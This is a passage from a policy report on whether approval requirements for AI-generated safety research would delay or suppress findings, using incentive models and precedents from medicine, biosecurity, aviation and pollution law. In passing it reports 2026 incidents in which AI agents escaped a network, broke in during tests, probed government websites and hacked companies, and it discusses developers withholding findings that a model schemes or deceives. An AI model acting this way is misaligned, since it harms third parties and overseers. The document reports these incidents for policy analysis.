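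If a rule made developers submit every AI-generated safety result, a developer that feared what its agents would find could decide not to run the study. A rule that covered only results the developer wanted to publish or rely on would avoid this problem, but the developer could then run the study and withhold a bad result. Developers would still test for flaws that customers notice, such as a model that invents test results, because those flaws reduce sales. They would be most tempted not to test for scheming, which might never show in ordinary use.

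*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models how approval affects the amount of evidence an applicant gathers. An *informer*, such as a drug company, pays for research step by step to persuade an *evaluator*, such as a drug regulator. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose a training method has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and the developer keeps testing until it has either refuted the method or reached the confidence the panel requires. Honest testing can't change the average probability that the method is sound, so the chance of reaching a required confidence of *S* is 0.5/*S*. If the panel requires 60 percent confidence, the method has an 83 percent chance of approval, and 40 percent of approved methods are unsound. Raising the requirement to 95 percent lowers these figures to 53 percent and 5 percent.

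The stricter standard removes most of the errors, but it also makes some research not worth starting. If approval is worth 10 to the developer and the tests cost 6, the developer can expect to gain 2.3 under the lax standard and lose 0.7 under the strict one. The real loss would be larger, because reaching 95 percent confidence takes more tests than reaching 60 percent.

Henry and Ottaviani conclude that the informer should keep decision-making authority if information is costly enough. This argument is weaker for AI developers than for drug companies, because an AI agent's experiments can cost a few dollars an hour. The result also depends on measuring benefit as the sum of the informer's and evaluator's payoffs, which counts harm to the public only as far as the evaluator cares about it.

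In the 2014 working version of Henry and Ottaviani's paper, the applicant could withhold information strategically. AI agents would make this easy because they can repeat experiments with little effort. If a useless method has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that runs the test 20 times has a 64 percent chance of at least one pass. A panel that saw only the pass would be badly misled, so it would need the record of every run.

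### A threshold at three weeks

Suppose a developer has a favourable safety finding. Formal approval would be worth 10 to the developer, in credibility with regulators and other researchers. The panel rejects 20 percent of submissions, and each week of waiting reduces the value of submitting by 1. A blog post that claims too little to need approval is worth 5 and can be published immediately. Submitting the finding is worth 0.8 × 10 − *w*, or 8 − *w*, where *w* is the length of the review in weeks. The developer therefore prefers the blog post if the review takes more than three weeks.

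In general, the threshold is ((1 − *f*)*A* − *N*)/*d*, where *f* is the chance of rejection, *A* the value of approval, *N* the value of the informal note and *d* the cost of a week's delay. Small changes to the rule or to the pace of research can move it a long way:

| Change to the example | Longest review the developer will accept |
|---|---|
| None | 3 weeks |
| The developer may publish a rejected finding as a note | 4 weeks |
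| Faster research raises the cost of a week's delay to 2 | 1.5 weeks |
| Only approved results count in a safety case, so a note is worth 1 | 7 weeks |
| The rule covers notes as well, so the alternative is silence | 8 weeks |

The fourth row describes a reliance gate. Other researchers can still learn about the finding from a blog post, but the post no longer helps the developer justify releasing its model. The developer will therefore tolerate a longer wait if it needs this particular finding. If it can build the safety case from other evidence, the approved result is worth much less than 10, and the threshold falls again.

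The last row shows the risk of closing the informal route. A regulator that objects to blog posts might extend the rule to cover them. If review takes between three and eight weeks, the developer then submits findings it would otherwise have posted. But it withholds them if review takes longer, as it does in the report's opening example, where the two-month review is nearly nine weeks.

If a developer may post a note and also submit the full result, it gets the note's value of 5 immediately, and approval adds another 5 with a probability of 80 percent, or 4 on average. If each week of waiting subtracts 0.5, submitting is worthwhile for any review shorter than eight weeks. Whether developers treat informal release as a substitute for review therefore depends partly on whether the rule lets them do both.

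### Unwelcome findings

The threshold assumes that the developer wants people to know what it finds. But its agents might discover that a released model still deceives users. Say the harm to the developer, in lost sales and regulatory attention, is 4 from a confirmed result, 2 from a blog post and 0 from silence. The blog post does less harm because it gives critics less to cite. The developer then does best by staying silent, whether the review takes four weeks or a day.

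The chance of exposure matters far more. If there is a one in ten chance that a withheld finding will leak and the developer will lose 30 as a result, withholding it means an average loss of 3, and the blog post becomes the option with the smallest loss. But a developer that expects leaks could also choose not to run the study.

Developers do publish some findings that embarrass them. Anthropic reported that its agents' best training method gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, announced in March 2025 that a technique it had invested in heavily was doing worse than simpler ones. Such reports earn researchers a reputation for honesty and may help companies recruit better staff. But both examples concern a disappointing research method, and admitting that does a company much less harm than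 admitting that a product is dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell how many findings companies have withheld.

An approval requirement would harm a willing developer most in these cases, because it would have to wait for permission to warn its users. A reluctant developer could submit the warning and then cite the pending review as a reason to say nothing.

### Informal release is already normal

Much safety research never passes through formal review. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) listed 13 documents on safety cases for advanced AI, from groups such as the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Anthropic. They report that none of the cited work on such safety cases had been formally peer reviewed, and suggest the likely reason is the field's short timeframes. The list is weak evidence about safety research in general, because they call it illustrative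 and two of the 13 documents are company policies, which companies would not submit to a journal.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticize how AI developers write safety cases as well as the lack of peer review. In industries such as aviation, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and update it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly write theirs once a model exists, to argue that it is safe to deploy. A developer that assembles its case at the end can choose which results to include. If it had to log hazards and test results from the start, unwelcome results would already be on record. This would make withholding harder without causing delays, though only an auditor with access could check that the log was complete.

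Developers also run blogs for work they don't intend to turn into papers. Anthropic's alignment team introduced its blog as a place for research notes and early findings that don't justify a full publication but might help others in the field. OpenAI has an alignment research blog and a series of misalignment reports. One of these reports was online by 25 September 2026, five days after the network escape it described. If an AI-assisted report of that kind had needed a four-week review, it would not have appeared until late October.

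A blog post can still receive outside scrutiny. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, posted on the company's alignment blog, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that its deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. They published two reviews alongside the report, one by others at the company and one by METR, which had seen the report both with and without its redactions. METR could not have stopped the report, but because its review was published, readers would have been able to see if the developer had ignored a hostile one.

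### Vetting at Google DeepMind and Meta

Companies also withhold findings through internal approval. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that made its Gemini model look bad.

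A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the changes helped researchers, who had been frustrated by working on papers that could never be approved. The person added that the company still published hundreds of papers a year. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. DeepMind's side replied that the company doesn't block security research and gives the affected firm time to fix a flaw before publication.

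If this account is right, DeepMind's embargo falls largely on capabilities research, because rivals can use those papers and the delay benefits the company. Requiring approval only for safety research would reverse the current order, in which safety methods are among the easier results to publish because companies lose little by sharing them. But the reported reluctance to publish papers that make Gemini look bad would affect safety research too, since a comparison of how often different models misbehave will reflect poorly on at least one developer.

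In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality products. According to the Washington Post, documents given to Congress described lawyers screening, editing and sometimes vetoing studies of young users. Meta had tightened its procedures after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021.

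Meta replied that the claims rested on leaked documents selected to create a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since the start of 2022. The research was not about AI, and the two sides still disagree about what the documents show. If the researchers are right, though, the leak made Meta more careful about what its staff wrote down, as one would expect from Matthews and Postlewaite's argument. That would suggest that a higher risk of exposure does not reliably lead to more disclosure.

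### When outside evaluators need permission

Some outside evaluators have already needed a developer's approval to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own risks. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers report that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed, although they clarified some wording and improved a method after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic's veto was a publication gate on safety research by the definition used here, and in this case it seems to have done little harm.

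The assessment of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research turned out differently because Anthropic redacted it heavily. METR had kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists, which meets part of the condition for unravelling. But they can't infer that it is bad news, since Anthropic has a plausible commercial reason to hide it.

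Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called the redactions a trade-off, thought the company had made the right decision, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

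His argument has some force, since the evidence was about what makes capabilities research faster. Anthropic also let an unwelcome conclusion stand. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Still, nobody without access to the redacted details can tell whether they would have made that conclusion stronger or weaker, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

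Redaction on this scale may be unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

Anthropic has since loosened its control. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. The change followed concern among researchers that AI companies had too much influence over outside reviews. If a government required approval for AI-generated safety research, these evaluators could again have to wait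 to publish, because they use AI agents in their work.

### Incidents that became public late

Several incidents from 2026 reached the public only after a delay. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that happened during tests going back to April. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. According to the headline of a September Fortune report cited by Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks after its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Reuters on three companies hacked by Google's Gemini, a case that became public through the Wall Street Journal.

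A company that announces an incident late may have discovered it late rather than hidden it. Before the summer, Anthropic was checking only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, so it may have learned of its incidents late. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. To judge whether a company concealed an incident, an investigator would need to know when the company first learned of it as well as when it was announced.

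The companies' public explanations have mostly covered what caused the incidents and how they were fixed. The pauses and stricter test conditions that followed suggest that the companies took the incidents seriously, but these measures do not explain the timing.

Unlike research findings, incidents leave traces on other people's systems. Pistillo and colleagues cite work by Transluce, a research group that found signs of rogue agents on urlquery.net, a public website for scanning web addresses. If a company finds in internal tests that its model lies, outsiders would normally learn of it only from the company, a leak or an evaluator with access. Developers are therefore under less pressure to disclose a research finding than an incident, even when the finding matters more.

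An approval rule could delay a company's public explanation of an incident, even though nobody proposes a review before a company admits a mistake. Companies investigate incidents by having AI systems read thousands of transcripts, and the resulting analysis could count as AI-generated safety research. A company could then meet its duty to tell a regulator about the incident while its public account of the cause waited for approval.

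### What approval would add to existing habits

Much safety research already appears in blog posts, so an approval rule would change the number of posts less than the three-week threshold suggests. The results most likely to move to blog posts are those that researchers now write up as full papers, with strong claims and enough detail for others to test them. To stay outside the rule, a developer would have to weaken the claims or leave out the evidence. Other researchers would still hear about the method but would find it harder to discover a flaw. Some developers would probably avoid approval this way, as some researchers in other fields avoid ethics review, though neither the model nor the record shows how many.

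Developers already have good reasons to hide capabilities methods and embarrassing findings, but few reasons to hide a safety method that works, since publishing it earns credit and gives rivals little commercial help. A slow review would give them one. The invented developer with a favourable finding would stay silent instead of publishing at once if the review took more than eight weeks and covered informal notes. If the finding was unwelcome, silence was already in the developer's interest, so the rule would mainly add an excuse.

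A publication gate would probably suppress more favourable results than unfavourable ones. It would do the most damage if it covered blog posts, had a long queue and kept its list of submissions secret. A reliance gate gives developers much less reason to hide favourable results, because they can publish while they wait for approval. It does little to get unfavourable results disclosed unless the reviewer can also see the studies that developers chose not to submit.

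## Evidence from medicine, biology, aviation and air pollution rules

In the United States, a doctor may change how she treats all her patients without asking a committee. If she sets up a federally funded study to find out whether the change helps, an *institutional review board* (IRB), a committee that examines plans for research on people, normally has to approve the study first. Biology, aviation and air pollution control have similar rules, and some have lasted long enough for researchers to look for their effects.

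### A checklist in Michigan

Many intensive care patients have a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In 2003 Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, and Michigan's hospital association planned a programme to prevent these infections. Its best-known part was a checklist of five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin and removing catheters patients no longer need. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, 103 intensive care units, which together had 85 percent of the state's intensive care beds, completed the programme.

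Pronovost and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in December 2006. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. *Explaining Matching Michigan* judges that the effect was probably real, partly because hospitals in a later randomised trial elsewhere improved faster than the general trend. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Deaths in hospital fell more in 95 of the Michigan hospitals than in 364 others in the region, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more.

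The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the federal ethics rules, then investigated. The Johns Hopkins review board had exempted the project under a provision for studies of existing records. In July 2007, OHRP (2007) found that the provision did not apply, because the records did not yet exist when the board received the application in September 2003. Hopkins argued that the Michigan hospitals had been improving care, which needs no approval, rather than doing research. OHRP answered that an activity can be both. The grant application and the published paper both stated hypotheses, and the paper called the programme a "study intervention".

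By November, according to a second letter from OHRP, the hospital association had told its members to suspend everything connected with the project until a board approved it. Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* reports that this paused the collection of follow-up data. On 30 December the surgeon Atul Gawande called the decision "bizarre and dangerous" in the New York Times. OHRP replied that it had never stopped hospitals from using the checklist to improve care. It also had a reasonable case for review because, according to its statement in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, nobody had previously proven that the programme reduced the infections.

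OHRP (2008) closed the case on 14 February, 100 days after the November letter, because the hospitals were by then using the programme only as routine care. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of patients' consent. According to the Society of Hospital Medicine, the government strongly encouraged hospitals nationwide to adopt the programme.

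Later that year Pronovost asked whether hospitals in other states needed approval to adopt the same five practices. OHRP replied in *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) that they did not, because the hospitals believed the programme worked and wanted to improve care. Hospitals that introduced or altered the programme to answer a research question would have needed approval, and might have had to wait for it.

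The record documents a hold on data collection, but nobody appears to have measured whether it harmed patients. Review did not delay the main study, which had finished in September 2005 and had been mistakenly exempted from full review. The units recorded about 20,000 catheter-days a month, so a fall of 6.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days means roughly 120 fewer infections a month. A two-month delay to the start might therefore have led to a couple of hundred more infections. This estimate assumes that the programme caused the whole fall and worked at full strength immediately, and both assumptions are doubtful.

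Requiring approval at every site would also have been harder on some hospitals than others. In Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*, Pronovost points out that 40 percent of Michigan's hospitals are rural and raises a concern about fairness to them. A review board is a bigger burden for a small hospital than for a university. Small AI safety groups would probably face the same problem if every organisation needed its own approval.

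The case is a good example of how a one-sided gate can arise. No official wanted to hold up infection control, but the rules covered research, and measuring a safety improvement counted as research. An AI developer could likewise be free to use an honesty method its staff believed in, yet need permission to test it properly. The case is much weaker evidence on whether a gate would improve AI safety results, because an IRB mainly protects the people in a study, while a panel like the one in the opening example would have to decide whether a finding was correct.

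### Objections to experiments

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer at the Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania, thinks people often demand justification for experiments when they should demand it for untested practices. A hospital director who imposes an untested practice on every patient is also experimenting, but learns nothing from it. In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations such as health systems often have an ethical obligation to run experiments, because they control what happens to people who cannot easily go elsewhere.

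*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies in which 5,873 participants read about a decision and rated it. In one story, described in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, a director wanted doctors to follow safety procedures that prevent infections. He could print the procedures on every doctor's badge, print them on posters, or randomly assign patients to a doctor with one or the other and compare infection rates. Participants often approved of using either policy for everyone but disapproved of the experiment comparing them.

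Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected to the statistics. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3. But every participant rates the experiment 1, because it will give some patients the policy that participant dislikes. The experiment then looks far less popular than either policy, although nobody dislikes experiments as such. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested, out of the original nine.

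Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had the same people judge two policies and an experiment comparing them. Many approved of both policies but objected to the experiment. Later papers disagreed about how general this effect is. Mazar and colleagues (2023) replicated one of the original studies, but got mostly null results from six altered versions and concluded that the effect does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the six versions changed too many things at once to show why the effect had weakened.

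Some people clearly react this way in some settings, but the size of the effect depends on details that researchers have not identified. The studies also measured opinions about short stories, so they cannot show how long committees delay research. They are relevant to AI mainly because the people who write the rules may share this intuition. A lawmaker who does may be more troubled by an agent that deliberately provokes deception in a test than by a developer that releases a model without testing it for deception.

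### Papers per research dollar

US law designates certain dangerous microbes and toxins as *select agents*. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possesses select agents, and added background checks and security requirements. The rules are meant to keep these agents from terrorists, but they also apply to scientists who develop vaccines and treatments. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), a review by a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who helped set up the original rules, relays a complaint from two researchers, Casadevall and Relman. They argue that someone with some training in microbiology can isolate many of these agents from nature, so the rules may do less to stop an attacker than to slow people preparing defenses against an attack.

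Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for such a slowdown by counting papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002 and comparing them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
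|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Costs also rose for *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing each increase by the one for *Klebsiella* leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

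Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect. Morse notes that the analysis did not account for the kind of research, or for the price of animals and of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Government funding for the field also rose sharply after 2001. That alone can lower the number of papers per dollar, because papers appear years after the grants that paid for them, and because the best projects may already have had funding. The total number of papers on the regulated microbes rose after 2002 even as the number per dollar apparently fell, though without the extra money the total might well have fallen.

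The effects on people and partnerships were mixed. Dias and colleagues found that new scientists entered the field after 2002 but many soon left, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola, and more institutions took part in the research than before.

Researchers' own accounts are more dramatic. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, the army virologist Lisa Hensley recalls that clearance to enter her highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. About a decade later, a newcomer waited six to nine months for access to a lower-security laboratory, just to begin training. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to obtain a virus sample from a soldier who had died in Afghanistan. Some other researchers said that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. These accounts come from people frustrated by the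 rules, and nobody checked them against a comparison group. Hensley also says that the army adds its own requirements. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* confirms that government agencies have added stricter programmes to the general rules, so some of the delay that researchers blame on Congress comes from their employers.

Surveys are stronger evidence than anecdotes but weaker than direct measurements. Morse reports that about 40 percent of select-agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 had spent research money on required security upgrades, and that over 20 percent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 percent of respondents agreed that the government should regulate these microbes.

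Nobody has measured the benefit of the rules well either. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. But no comparable record exists from before the rules, so these figures cannot show how many thefts the rules prevented.

Select-agent rules are most comparable to controls on dangerous AI experiments, such as the cyber evaluations that Anthropic now places extra conditions on. The rules control who may handle a hazard, but they don't require a panel to check whether a paper's conclusions are right. Much of their cost also goes into guards, cameras and walls, whereas a review panel for AI results would mostly take time. The drop in papers per dollar therefore doesn't predict how much a review panel would slow AI safety research.

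Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, interviewed researchers, laboratory staff and public health officials about the select-agent rules and the policies on research that could be misused. They concluded that estimates of review time should count every proposal the reviewers see, including those that turn out to be exempt, and the time spent documenting exemptions. This applies to AI too, because someone would have to decide whether each result counted as safety research before its review could begin. If agents produced 1,000 results a week and each took ten minutes to sort, the sorting would require about four full-time people.

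The government eventually eased the problem by grouping the agents by risk. The 2005 version of the regulation applied the same controls to every listed agent, and a federal advisory board complained that this hampered work on the less dangerous ones. A 2010 order directed officials to identify the agents that posed the greatest risk, and a panel chose 13 for the strictest security. An AI rule could similarly reserve long reviews for the few results that determine whether a developer deploys a powerful model.

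### Safety equipment in small aircraft

Grading by risk also shaped a reform at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most small aircraft have an approved design, and their owners generally have to use FAA-approved parts and installation methods when adding equipment. They don't have to add safety equipment beyond the required instruments. An old aeroplane could therefore fly legally for decades without an *angle-of-attack indicator*, which shows a pilot how close the wing is to losing lift, but an owner who wanted to install one had to buy equipment that had gone through an expensive approval process. Owners of home-built aircraft, which follow looser rules, could fit cheaper versions.

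In 2014 the FAA simplified approval for these indicators, and in March 2016 it extended the idea to other safety equipment that the rules do not require. Manufacturers still apply for approval, but the process is lighter if a failure of the device would do little harm. Pilots may use the device in addition to the required instruments but not in place of them.

The reform is an example of how a rule could be written, but it provides little evidence about delay. The FAA changed the policy for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, and other equipment, training and flying habits changed in the same years. There appears to be no controlled estimate of how many accidents the old approval process caused or how many the new one prevented. The FAA accepted the complaint that approval costs kept useful devices out of cockpits, which is plausible, but its agreement doesn't show how large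 the effect was.

The condition about replacement would transfer easily to AI. If a developer adds an honesty method devised by an AI agent to its usual training and keeps every other safeguard, a failure of the method would probably leave the model about as safe as before, so a quick check may be enough. If the developer instead switches off a monitor because it believes the method has made the model honest, a failure could be serious, and a slow review makes more sense. The comparison is imperfect because an extra cockpit instrument rarely changes how the engine runs, whereas retraining a model to fix one fault can alter its behaviour elsewhere, as seems to have happened in the AAR project.

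### Pollution controls that add pollution

Air pollution law has dealt with that kind of side effect for decades. Under *New Source Review*, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, a company needs a permit to build a large new source of pollution or to modify an old one in a way that significantly raises emissions. An old plant that changes nothing can keep polluting at its existing rate without this permit.

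A pollution control can count as such a modification. For example, a factory can burn off solvent vapours in a thermal oxidiser, but the flame produces nitrogen oxides. The factory may then need a permit to reduce its pollution, although it needed none to keep releasing the vapours. By law, the authorities have up to a year to decide on a complete application for the largest projects.

The Environmental Protection Agency exempted pollution control projects at power plants in 1992 and wrote a broader exemption into its rules in 2002. In June 2005 a federal appeals court struck down the exemption in *New York v. EPA*. The judges held that the agency could not create an exemption by itself, because Congress had defined a modification as a change that increases any air pollutant and had made no exception for projects with a net benefit.

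There was also a practical argument for the ruling. Deciding whether a project is good for the environment on balance means weighing one pollutant against another, and people living near the plant may disagree with the company about the weights. AI developers would face a similar judgement if a method made a model less deceptive but worse at refusing dangerous requests. If "safety improvements" were exempt from approval, the developer would decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile, unless someone outside checked.

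In a 2004 study of manufacturing plants in New York State between 1980 and 1990, List, Millimet and McHone found that New Source Review slowed the modification of existing plants and did little to hasten the closure of dirty ones. This measured effect fits the worry that requiring approval for changes protects what already exists. But the study covered modifications in general, many of which would have increased production rather than reduced pollution. It does not show how many pollution controls companies abandoned after 2005.

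The comparison with AI also has limits. New Source Review covers both harmful expansions and helpful controls, so it favours leaving plants as they are. A rule that covered only AI safety research would instead favour capabilities research, which would continue while safety work waited for approval.

### Results that researchers commit to in advance

Medicine also provides some of the best evidence that early scrutiny makes results more reliable. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards.

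All of the later trials had registered their main outcome in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. A trial measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of arteries, and researchers who can choose the main outcome after seeing the data can choose whichever one improved. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to report that outcome as the main one, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported a success, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

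Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Every trial after 2000 registered and no earlier trial did, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around the same time. They rule out some alternative explanations. For example, the later trials compared drugs with placebos about as often as the earlier ones did. Others remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute was more involved in designing the later trials. According to their table, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. Registration could still have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it came too late to shape the original designs.

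Trial registration gives only limited support for an approval gate, because it makes a trial's plan public without requiring anyone to judge the plan before the trial goes ahead. If registration improved the results, it did so without a review queue. The short papers that AARs write before training a model similarly commit them to a plan.

*Registered reports* are closer to an approval requirement. A journal's reviewers examine a study's plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the result whichever way it comes out. In a 2021 study, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported each paper's first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

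The second figure is too high to be an accurate record of what psychologists found. Suppose a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80 percent of studies would support their hypotheses. On the same assumptions, a rate of 44 percent would be expected if about half of the hypotheses were true. Psychologists must therefore be leaving failed studies out of ordinary papers, adjusting hypotheses to fit the data, or both.

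But researchers chose which format to use, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because someone doubted the results, and doubtful hypotheses should fail more often. The format also makes two changes at once, because reviewers both improve the plan and promise publication, which removes the reason to hide a failure. Requiring approval for AI safety results would bring outside scrutiny without that promise. It might give researchers more reason to hide failures, since a panel would be more likely to approve a success.

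Positive results became rarer in both comparisons, as one would expect if scrutiny removed false ones. But neither comparison measures how many published results were wrong, so neither provides the error rates needed for the earlier calculation.

Both practices suit studies that test a definite claim, such as a safety assessment's claim that a model will not scheme. A developer could commit in advance to which tests it would count. Early exploration is different because researchers need to follow unexpected results. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, a fixed sequence of steps held the agents back.

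### How often researchers avoid review

Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher proposed in a 2005 article on the "IRB paradox" that ethics boards can provoke the dishonesty they exist to prevent. Researchers who feel that a board has treated them unfairly may deceive it, and the board will rarely find out. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher drew on research finding that people in organisations follow rules more willingly when they think the procedure is fair. The article does not estimate how many researchers deceive their boards.

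A survey published in *Nature* the same year gives a rough rate. Martinson, Anderson and de Vries asked US scientists with federal health funding about their own misconduct over the previous three years. Of the 3,247 anonymous respondents, 0.3 percent (about ten people) admitted ignoring major requirements for research on people, and 7.6 percent (about 250) admitted getting around minor ones.

These rates are probably too low for scientists who face an ethics board, because the survey also included scientists who never study people. If half of those who replied did research on people, about 15 percent of them admitted breaking minor requirements. Some who broke the rules may also have denied it or not answered the survey. In a later analysis, the same group found that scientists who thought they had been treated unfairly reported more misbehaviour. This fits Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's argument,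 but people who break rules may describe the system as unfair to excuse themselves.

The survey suggests that a rule for AI would lead to a lot of corner-cutting but little open defiance. That estimate may be too optimistic. A scientist who deceives an ethics board risks a career, usually for convenience. A company whose rivals are about to release a model has much more to gain from deception, and it can tell a whole department how to describe its results.

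Nobody appears to have measured how often researchers call a study quality improvement to avoid review. The quality-improvement label was used in the Michigan case, but the case does not show an intention to evade, since the investigators had applied to their own board, which made the mistake. OHRP later required an audit of other quality-improvement work at Johns Hopkins. The university also wrote a new policy stating that evaluating an established programme to improve it is not research on people. OHRP objected that this "is not always true", so even lawyers and ethics staff trying to comply had trouble telling what counted as research.

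*Survey shows QI projects do get some oversight* reports that projects labeled quality improvement often get some supervision, though the supervisors lack ethics training and independence. Journals also make the label less attractive. According to *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, many will not publish original data from a project that no accredited board has approved. But a hospital that only wants to fix a problem doesn't need to publish, and neither does an AI developer that only wants to use a method. Journals would therefore put little pressure on developers to seek approval for the results that matter most to a reliance gate.

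Scientists may also avoid the rules by giving up the research. Berger and colleagues heard that delays may lead scientists to switch to microbes the rules do not cover, and that some institutions had stopped supporting select-agent research because of cost and paperwork. They interviewed a limited number of people and did not try to count how often this happened. Casadevall and Relman suggested that many laboratories destroyed collections of microbes instead of registering them. Morse thinks this claim needs better data, since some collections may have disappeared for lack of money. If the accounts are right, the rules drove away careful scientists who wanted to comply but could not justify the expense.

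Companies had a simpler way to avoid New Source Review, which does not require a permit for routine maintenance. In 1999 the US government sued seven electricity companies, accusing them of making major modifications to coal-fired power plants without permits. The companies said the work was routine maintenance, and several later settled and agreed to install pollution controls. The government found these projects because power plants are hard to hide and their owners keep construction records. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect an AI safety result that a developer had filed as ordinary engineering.

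## Proposals that favour safety research, and the problem of telling it from capabilities research

A regulator worried about errors in AI-generated research could apply one rule to both safety and capabilities teams, or reserve part of a developer's resources for safety, rather than make only safety teams wait. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 include both approaches. Most require someone to decide which research counts as safety research, which is often hard.

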